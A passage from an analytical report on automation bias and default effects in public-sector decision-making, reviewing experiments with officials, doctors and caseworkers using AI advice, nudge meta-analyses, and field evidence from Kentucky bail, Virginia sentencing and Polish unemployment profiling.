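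The pattern reversed among civil servants, with 5.0 per cent following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 per cent against the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They concede that participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly since a panel with links to the government had invited them. If the scandal was responsible, nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

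### Overseers who followed fair and unfair advice alike

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a larger test, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

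About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but neither had much effect on their choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always accepting the AI's choice.

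Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Override rates would not have revealed this effect, because individual reviewers could often disagree with the generic AI while the group's decisions as a whole moved towards its bias.

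Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, but the AI did not amplify those preferences, which had about as much influence on people who decided alone. The experiment paid people to follow the generic AI's discriminatory advice, because that AI predicted performance somewhat better, at least on the data used to build it. Real employers may unintentionally do the same. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

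### Doctors, health workers and chatbots

The teacher scores and the hiring tool gave people a number or grade. A language model gives reasons in fluent prose, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive. Most of the good trials with professionals come from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors catch errors that researchers planted in AI suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower. In the newsletter AI-Rx, Patel reports that the first group scored 84.9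 per cent and the second scored 14 percentage points lower, with an 18-point gap on the doctors' top diagnosis.

These numbers don't isolate deference, because the comparison group had flawless help. Some of the 14 points may reflect good advice that the other group lacked, and a group without ChatGPT might have scored somewhere in between. Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the trial shows only that training did not make them immune. It does not establish Patel's inference that training cannot fix the problem, since untrained doctors might have done worse.

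Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the first problem by having doctors answer before they saw any advice. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and citations given by CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources, and could then change their own. The researchers did not plant errors, so any wrong answers the doctors saw were ones CORA had produced itself.

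The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times and changed it 17 times. Much of the difference lay in how the doctors judged CORA's citations. They kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the gap.

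Still, the finding is worrying for casework, where tools increasingly link each statement to a document in the file. A summary that gives Maria's income as 1,900 euros could cite her latest payslip, which does show that figure. A caseworker who follows the link will find the citation accurate and may stop there, without noticing that the summary misinterprets the figure.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They moved to the AI's side of an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The 38 new mistakes give an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. This rate is not directly comparable with the 35 per cent of wrong answers that CORA's doctors gave in to, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the rate for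 CORA's doctors is about 2 per cent, or 17 dermatology answers out of 736. An agency could therefore choose to report a reassuring or an alarming figure for the same reviewers.

Time pressure did not make the pathology experts switch more often, but when they did switch, their estimates ended up further from the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. This supports the idea that reviewers disagree less when disagreeing takes more effort, which is one suspected step between a mandate to use AI and missed errors. However, labelling data carries lower stakes than refusing a benefit.

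The highest rate of accepting wrong advice comes from *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), in which health workers judged a chatbot's answers. In clear-cut cases, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and 90 per cent when the chatbot was presented as a friend and fellow health worker. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searching for information agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. A fraud score conveys almost no warmth or friendliness, so the older research on statistical tools may underestimate how much people defer to present AI.

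The trial closest to public administration had more encouraging results. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult questions about programmes such as food stamps, had experts verify the answers, and tested caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles with and without chatbot suggestions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of the chatbot, reports that it raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. These caseworkers help people claim benefits but do not decide the claims, so an official may still catch their errors later. That safeguard would be weaker if the caseworkers and officials used the same model.

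### The cost of ignoring good advice

People can trust automated advice too little as well as too much. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make similar mistakes, a tendency the researchers called algorithm aversion. By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experience of failure may explain part of the difference, and the Dutch civil servants who had just lived through a scandal fit that explanation.

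Doctors in the CORA trial sometimes followed bad advice, but they more often ignored good advice. In the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the system was correct, they took its advice 110 times and ignored it 61 times. They gave in to bad advice 17 times. According to the trial's figures, CORA was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with a similar result. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly on its own. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but needed more time.

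Supporters of AI by default could reasonably take this as an argument for pushing officials to follow the system more often. But blanket acceptance would also have introduced mistakes in the 31 cases where doctors rightly kept their own answers. Exam questions count every mistake equally, but a benefits office has reason not to. If it wrongly pays Maria for a month, it loses some money and can try to recover it, but if it wrongly refuses her, she might lose the flat. The argument also holds only if the system is more accurate than the official on the cases at hand. The doctors' trial established this for dermatology questions, but few agencies have established it for their own files.

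An agency should want officials to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Encouraging them to rely on advice more, or less, across the board improves one and worsens the other. In *The Decision to Verify*, some participants checked every answer because they assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a need to check. An average reliance rate would not show this difference. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that people can partly learn to tell good advice from bad.

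### What experiments leave out

These experiments were short. Skitka's students spent little more than an hour on their flights, the hiring professionals made 12 choices, and the doctors shown planted errors saw six cases. Mistakes were also common, because researchers need enough of them to measure. By contrast, a caseworker who handles 30 files a day with a system that is wrong in one file in 50 would meet about three errors among 150 files each week, and often nobody would tell her which ones they were. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, checking declines under these conditions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likewise warn that deference may grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

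Routine use can also lead people to rely on a tool less. Caseworkers in Los Angeles also used the chatbot in real work during a 14-week trial, and Digital Government Hub reports that use tended to decline. Those caseworkers could stop opening the chatbot, but when a workflow puts AI output in every file by default, a caseworker who has lost faith in it can only ignore or dispute it.

Few participants had to meet a quota. The pathology trial put experts under time pressure only for the length of an experiment, which is very different from a daily target that affects a contract or a promotion. Participants also faced no real sanctions. The hiring professionals had only a few euros at stake, and no applicant could sue them. The effect of real sanctions is hard to predict. An official who must answer for a wrong refusal might read the payslips more carefully, or she might follow the recommendation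 because it is easier to defend than her own judgement. In the Polish job centres where managers discouraged overrides, following the algorithm was the safer choice.

The experiments also didn't include an order from superiors to adopt AI. Skitka's students heard that the aid could be wrong, and the hiring professionals read that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. In a ministry that must move half its work to AI within two years, officials are likely to hear mainly about the benefits, from a manager whose own assessment depends on adoption.

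## How strong are defaults, and do they move professionals?

In published experiments, making an option the default raises the share of people who choose it by about 27 percentage points on average. Doctors, who decide for other people, also follow the defaults in their prescribing software, though the size of the effect varies widely between settings. An AI answer already entered on a form is both advice and a default. A caseworker may trust the software no more than she trusts a colleague and still let its refusal stand because it is already on the form.

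### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, distinguish three mechanisms, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that keeping the default takes less work than changing it. If the form already contains a refusal and a finished letter, the caseworker can approve the refusal with one key press. To grant the claim, she has to read the payslips, phone the employer and write a new letter. Keeping the default also takes less thought, because people may check only whether a pre-selected option is acceptable, without weighing the alternatives. An income above the limit is an acceptable reason to refuse Maria, so a caseworker who checks only for an acceptable reason will stop there.

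Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. With an AI-filled form, the caseworker may see two recommendations, one from the software that processed the file and one from the managers who decided to make its answer the default. In a study cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice.

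Endowment means that people treat the default as the status quo and give more weight to what they would lose by departing from it than to what they would gain. With the same payslips, granting the benefit may feel like giving away public money if the form starts at "refuse", while refusing it may feel like taking away Maria's rent if the form starts at "grant".

An adoption default could influence managers in similar ways. They have to write a justification to leave AI out, they know what their superiors want, and the old way of working now counts as the exception.

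### A pension plan that enrolled its members

In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company changed how new staff joined its 401(k) retirement savings plan. Until then, employees had to sign up, pick a contribution rate and choose among several funds. Afterwards the company enrolled all new staff automatically and put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, unless they opted out or chose a different rate or fund. The range of contribution rates, the investment options and the employer's matching payments stayed the same. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months.

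| | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Employees contributing exactly 3% of pay | 4.4% | 65.1% |
| Average contribution of those in the plan | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

Sixty-one per cent of the automatically enrolled employees kept both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that only about 1 per cent of earlier staff had picked. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea found that earlier access alone made almost no difference. They attribute the result partly to procrastination over a complicated choice and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company.

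Most of the people the default moved would otherwise have done nothing. A caseworker has to decide Maria's claim one way or another, so the better comparison is with employees who would have joined anyway and chosen their own rate. If automatic enrolment had only brought in people who would have stayed out, about 53 per cent of the new staff would have been at the default rate of 3 per cent. In fact 65 per cent were, so the default probably also displaced the choices of another 12 in every 100 employees, or roughly a third of those who would have joined without it.

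The default also narrowed the gap in participation between white and black employees from 21 percentage points to 7. But lower-paid participants were much more likely to stay with the default rate and fund. Of those earning under $20,000, 74 per cent did so, compared with 30 per cent of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. And the default was not a good savings plan for everyone. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the published paper's caution that automatic enrolment might lower total savings after only a few years, because so many people stay at the low rate.

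### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared opt-out, where people get something unless they decline it, with opt-in, where they have to ask for it. The default moved choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary), depending on the statistical model. Psychologists conventionally call this a medium effect. For yes-or-no choices, the effect was 27 percentage points.

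The average effect is a poor predictor of any particular default's effect. In 46 datasets the default had a clear positive effect, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it backfired. Sampling error explained only about 2 per cent of the variation between results.

Defaults were stronger for consumer purchases and somewhat weaker for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. To test the three mechanisms, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger them. Defaults were stronger where the design implied endorsement or made the default look like the status quo. Ease made no measurable difference, but the studies seldom varied how hard it was to opt out.

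Real institutions do vary how much effort it takes to opt out. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) pools interventions that make a choice easier or harder, and those that changed the effort involved had the largest average effect, at 0.52 standard deviations. The null result for ease is therefore weak evidence that requiring a page of written reasons for each override would do no harm.

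Defaults may also have more influence when people have little time. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) compared short and long decision times in four experiments and a pooled analysis with four pilot studies. It found that the default had a larger advantage when time was short, and a trivial or absent one when people had longer to decide. If this holds for casework, the same pre-filled refusal could have little effect on a caseworker with 30 minutes per file but strongly influence one with two.

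### How much of the publication-bias dispute concerns defaults?

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which can inflate the average effect. Some researchers argue that this bias explains most of the apparent success of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, such as defaults, reminders and messages about what other people do.

The dispute began when Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 400 effects from over 200 publications in *The effectiveness of nudging*. They estimated the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43, and the average for defaults at 0.62. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of how unsuccessful results go unpublished, and the overall average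 fell to 0.04.

Maier and colleagues did not give a figure for defaults alone. They put defaults in a "structure" group with changes such as altering the range of options. The corrected estimate for this group was 0.12, and the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an average effect as without one. For nudges that only provide information, the data in the main analysis were 34 times as likely without an average effect as with one.

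Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found averages near zero after correction, but they named defaults as an exception. They relied on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this exception, so it is not independent evidence. That meta-analysis included a test for missing studies, which suggested that large effects were, if anything, under-reported. Jachimowicz and colleagues urged caution because such tests can mislead when results vary so much.

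DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing results by obtaining the complete trial records of two units that run nudge experiments for American governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The published version of the paper attributes about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication. But DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that tested a default, and they note that institutional constraints largely prevented the units from changing defaults. The 1.4-point average therefore mainly reflects letters, emails and reminders.

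An average near zero can also hide large effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both critical reanalyses assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. If the average is near zero, that assumption implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. The same data would fit if most nudges did little and a few did a lot. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) also object to averaging very different interventions, and suggest that many researchers don't test defaults because they already know the effect.

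It is harder to know which nudges work. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) found that such messages had no remaining effect on health behaviour after correction. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a review of 14 meta-analyses that found no reliable way to identify the settings where nudges succeed. These findings give good reason to doubt the 27-point estimate for defaults, but little reason to think that defaults have no effect. The change at the American company was 49 points across whole annual cohorts of new staff, which is far too large to be due to chance, although it comes from one employer.

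### From savers to caseworkers

Even a correct average for consumers would probably overstate the effect of pre-filling on an official. The pooled experiments compare opt-out with opt-in, which is also a default, since people who do nothing go without. Suppose that half of all people would choose an option if they had to answer yes or no, but 63 per cent end up with it under opt-out and 37 per cent under opt-in. The gap is 26 points, but pre-selecting "yes" accounts for only 13 of them. A caseworker without AI resembles the people who have to answer, because an unanswered claim stays on her desk. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared defaults only with a forced choice of this kind.

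Savers also choose for themselves, often only once, and many have no firm preference, whereas a caseworker decides about strangers every day, under a law that makes some answers wrong. The meta-analysis found no clear difference in how well defaults work when a choice mainly benefits other people, but agreeing to donate money or organs is very different from judging someone's claim.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarises evidence that nudges have more effect on people who already wanted the option, and that telling people about a nudge does not weaken it. If both findings apply to officials, labelling the refusal as AI-generated would offer little protection, and the default would most influence caseworkers who were already inclined to refuse people like Maria.

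Consumer studies do support the conclusion that a default can change outcomes among officials even when every option stays open and the incentives stay the same. A working override button therefore does not prove that a default is harmless. The studies cannot show how large the effect on officials is, and they seldom measure whether the default made decisions better or worse.

### Doctors and pre-filled prescriptions

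Doctors are closer to caseworkers because they have training and legal responsibility, decide for others, and work through a queue with software that fills in part of the answer. Hospitals can also change a default overnight and measure the effect.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (2021) has the strongest design. It reports a trial covering 36 clinical sites, 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients who received a new prescription for opioid painkillers. Researchers randomly assigned sites to a uniform default of ten tablets, which raised the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. The total opioid dose that patients received over the following 30 days did not differ significantly, though the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Later prescriptions may have made up for part of the initial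 cut, whereas Maria would get a second decision only if she objected or applied again.

A larger change followed when a health system made a 90-day supply the default for statins, which lower cholesterol. According to *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (2025), the share of prescriptions for 90 days rose from 70.7 to 91.7 per cent. The adjusted increase was 20 percentage points relative to a thyroid drug used for comparison. Hispanic patients had been 19.9 points less likely than white patients to get the longer supply, and the gap fell to 6.9 points. Black patients and those on low incomes had also received it less often, and their gaps closed. Doctors changed the drug or its strength during the period about as often as before, so there was no sign that the longer supply was a mistake. The default reduced disparities that the doctors' own judgement had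 produced or at least left in place.

At a hospital in Bristol, staff removed a starch-based fluid from a prescribing template but left it available elsewhere in the system. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) reports that average use fell from 480 to 21 millilitres per patient. Doctors had already intended to use less starch, and there was no comparison group, so the template change may not explain the whole drop. Still, the case shows how much can depend on whether an option is on the first screen. Maria's caseworker will probably exclude fewer one-off payments from income if that requires opening another menu, while "refuse" and "request repayment" have buttons in view.

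Other evidence points the same way, but the results vary widely. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* reviewed eight articles on default quantities, six of which reported lower doses. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) pooled 37 studies of defaults and other nudges that encouraged clinicians to ask patients what they wanted from treatment. On average, the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation, but the range expected for a new study ran from a reduction of more than half to a 47-fold increase. None of the randomised trials in that review had a low risk of bias.

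Prompts that ask for an active choice, rather than setting a default, can also change what doctors order. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (2020) describes studies in which such prompts, given before the visit, increased orders for cancer screening and flu vaccination. For statins, they worked only in combination with feedback that compared doctors with their peers.

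These prescribing defaults suggest the same ten tablets or 90 days for everyone, so a doctor can easily see that the number is not a judgement about her patient. A language model, by contrast, writes a refusal that mentions Maria's name, her payslip and the income limit. This may make the endorsement more convincing, and the finished letter makes disagreeing more work. On the other hand, many doctors may hardly care whether a prescription lasts 30 or 90 days, whereas a caseworker might resist harder when a person's home is at stake.

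### Telling a default effect from automation bias

When a caseworker approves an AI's wrong recommendation to refuse a claim, the record cannot show whether she trusted the AI or just left a pre-selected answer alone. To separate the two, an experiment can vary the source of the advice and the way the form presents it. All participants judge the same claims, and some of the recommendations are wrong. Half of the participants learn that the recommendation comes from AI, and half that it comes from a colleague. Within each half, some find the recommended answer already selected, while the others see the same recommendation but have to select an answer themselves.

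The invented figures below are the percentages of wrong recommendations that each group might accept.

| Possible result | Colleague, empty box | Colleague, pre-selected | AI, empty box | AI, pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the default matters | 10 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Only the AI source matters | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Both matter and their effects add up | 10 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Each strengthens the other | 10 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
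| Neither matters | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If officials defer to a pre-filled AI decision only because it is the default, an agency could fix this by leaving the decision box empty and still showing the AI's advice. Replacing the AI with a human adviser would make no difference. If officials defer only because the advice comes from an AI, emptying the box would not help, and the agency would have to change how much they trust the system or whether they see its advice. If the two effects strengthen each other, separate studies of AI advice and of defaults would both look reassuring but greatly underestimate the danger of combining them.

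Equal results in all four groups would be harder to interpret, because officials might be following the advice to the same extent whatever its source, as with the Dutch teacher scores. A fifth group that sees no recommendation would show whether they were. The experiment should also count the correct recommendations that officials reject.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied whether a score came from an algorithm or from consultants, but participants always had to make the choice themselves. The opioid trial varied the pre-filled quantity, but not who had apparently recommended it. Jachimowicz and colleagues called for experiments that vary who set the default, including that person's status and purpose, which would help link the two kinds of research. Adding together the effects found in each kind would be guesswork, because the sum cannot distinguish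 between the last two patterns with an effect in the table.

The design also has to control for effort, since accepting a pre-selected answer saves at least a click, and in a real office it may save a phone call and a letter. Where the law attaches a presumption to a risk score, judges may also have to give legal reasons for departing from the default, so their decisions alone would not show which of these pressures had influenced them.

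## What happened where officials had to use an algorithm?

Officials required to use an algorithm have almost always followed it in some places and routinely overruled it in others. Polish job counsellors changed the computer's result in 0.58 per cent of cases, while judges in Kentucky rejected the recommended bail in roughly half. Both groups had the formal power to disagree, but doing so took much more effort in Poland, and the counsellors were far less independent than the judges.

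### Kentucky: a few words on the phone

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant and phones a judge, who decides within minutes on what terms the person may leave jail before trial. Judges often demand money. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* The version that took effect in March 2011 was a checklist that assigned points for things like missed court dates and pending cases. The employee told the judge only whether the points added up to low, moderate or high risk.

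In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, where it had been optional. The law also recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without money bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges who wanted to demand money anyway had to give a reason, but according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025), saying "flight risk" to the employee on the phone was enough.

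The recommendation for lenient bail covered 90 per cent of defendants, while judges had been granting it to only 32 per cent. The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but legislators chose the cutoff. They set it at 14 points, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

In the first evaluation of the law, published in 2018, the economist Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their bail decisions substantially, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. This may be partly because defendants who can afford money bail get out even when judges require it. Judges then drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose, and racial gaps in detention did not change once Stevenson allowed for regional trends. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) later used Kentucky as a case study to argue that the effects of such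 tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

Stevenson evaluated the whole package, while Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation from that of any information in the score. This was possible in Kentucky because the checklist stayed the same before and after the law. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and those with 14 as high risk, although their predicted risk was almost the same. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it.

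The recommendation caused only part of that gap. Before the law, when judges had no recommendation, the gap was already 6.5 points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the line and fewer of those defendants had earlier felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent of defendants just above the line who got lenient bail.

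Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made them part of the call, so the 6.2 points may partly reflect new information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, and puts the effect of the recommendation alone at 30 to 40 per cent. A second check comes from people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

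Across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, lenient bail rose from 31 to about 46 per cent. The recommendation changed 15 decisions in every 100, but judges still went against it slightly more often than they followed it.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public blames the judge, but a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, since the recommendation came from a statute. Albright mentions a similarly large effect in immigration detention, though the scores there changed at the same time as the recommendations.

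There is other evidence that judges use algorithms to protect themselves from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges up for re-election become much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then return to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants barely changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety. Unlike the operators in Elish's crumple zones, these judges could pass some of the blame to the algorithm, but only by agreeing with it. If an AI recommended refusing Maria's claim, a caseworker in the same position would take a greater personal risk by granting the claim than by refusing it.

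### Virginia: judges with other aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia built risk scores into its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The guidelines recommended diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders with low scores. Judges could set the recommendation aside.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it covered. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac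 found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Many of the departures involved young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so the tool gave young defendants high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. The judges may have understood the risk and thought something else mattered more, so "algorithm aversion" is a poor description of what they did. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the overrides were errors depends on which outcome one cares about more.

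Statewide, there was no sign that the tool changed racial disparities, though a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences remains possible. In the courts where the tool had most influence, disparities grew. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. This pattern in real sentencing decisions resembles selective adherence.

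The sex offence tool was intended to lengthen sentences, but it shortened them on average. Its only function was to authorise longer sentences for people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, but could not confirm, that low scores gave judges political protection when they wanted to be lenient. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

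Judges are much more independent than caseworkers. They answer to voters or to whoever reappoints them, and Kentucky's legislature could recommend lenient bail but could not have a supervisor monitor judges as they set bail by telephone. A benefits office can set daily targets for caseworkers, read every override and decline to renew a contract. The fading effects in Kentucky and Virginia are therefore weak evidence that a default's effect would also fade in an office where managers want it to last.

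### Poland: a warning on the screen

Polish job centres are a closer comparison. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* notes that all of them had to use a profiling tool between 2014 and 2019. The tool used the answers to 24 questions about each unemployed person. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor chose the rest from set options during an interview. The software then added up points and assigned one of three profiles. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from most employment programmes, and nobody could appeal against a profile.

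Counsellors could change the result, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that they had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change, and the ministry could then inspect the changes. Counsellors were reluctant to make changes, partly because the justification took time and partly because the ministry might scrutinise them. As the EDPS reported, some local managers also discouraged or banned changes.

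The 0.58 per cent figure comes from the ministry and dates from the scheme's early period. Later research gives a less precise figure of below 4 per cent. The ministry also reported that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with few changes overall, because each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average in 2014. If each person was profiled once, 0.58 per cent works out at an average of between one and two changes per counsellor.

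According to the ministry's training materials, counsellors could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. This guidance treated the override mainly as a defence against unemployed people who might try to cheat the system, and much less as a way to correct the system itself.

Counsellors also had little time for each interview. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took no more than four, which left about 15 seconds for each required question. One understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, enough to fill a working day. The reform had added profiling to the counsellors' duties without adding staff. These figures match the first steps in the suspected path from a mandate to missed errors, but there is no comparable record of how carefully counsellors assessed people before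 2014.

There are strong reasons to doubt that counsellors changed so few profiles because the profiles were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the tool failed basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. For example, internal ministry documents show that officials wanted about 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 in the second and 20 in the third, and adjusted the formula on pilot data to get close to those shares. The live system missed this target, with actual shares of 2, 65 and 33 per cent, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

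Counsellors had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they also chose the answers that went into the formula. The question about what made it hard for the person to find work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the problem was having no address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Others, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

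An override log does not record this kind of discretion. It also gave unemployed people little protection, since they could not see which answers the counsellor ticked. A current AI model could listen to the interview and fill in the form. The counsellor could then no longer influence the inputs, so the override button would matter more than it did in Poland.

Many counsellors treated the computer's result as final, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, so staff could dislike the system and still leave its results unchanged. *Human in the loop*, a seminar announcement from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, describes evidence from Sztandar-Sztanderska that front-line staff relied on the algorithm too much. *How Context Matters* attributes their weak oversight to policy,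 organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the cognitive limits that earlier research stressed.

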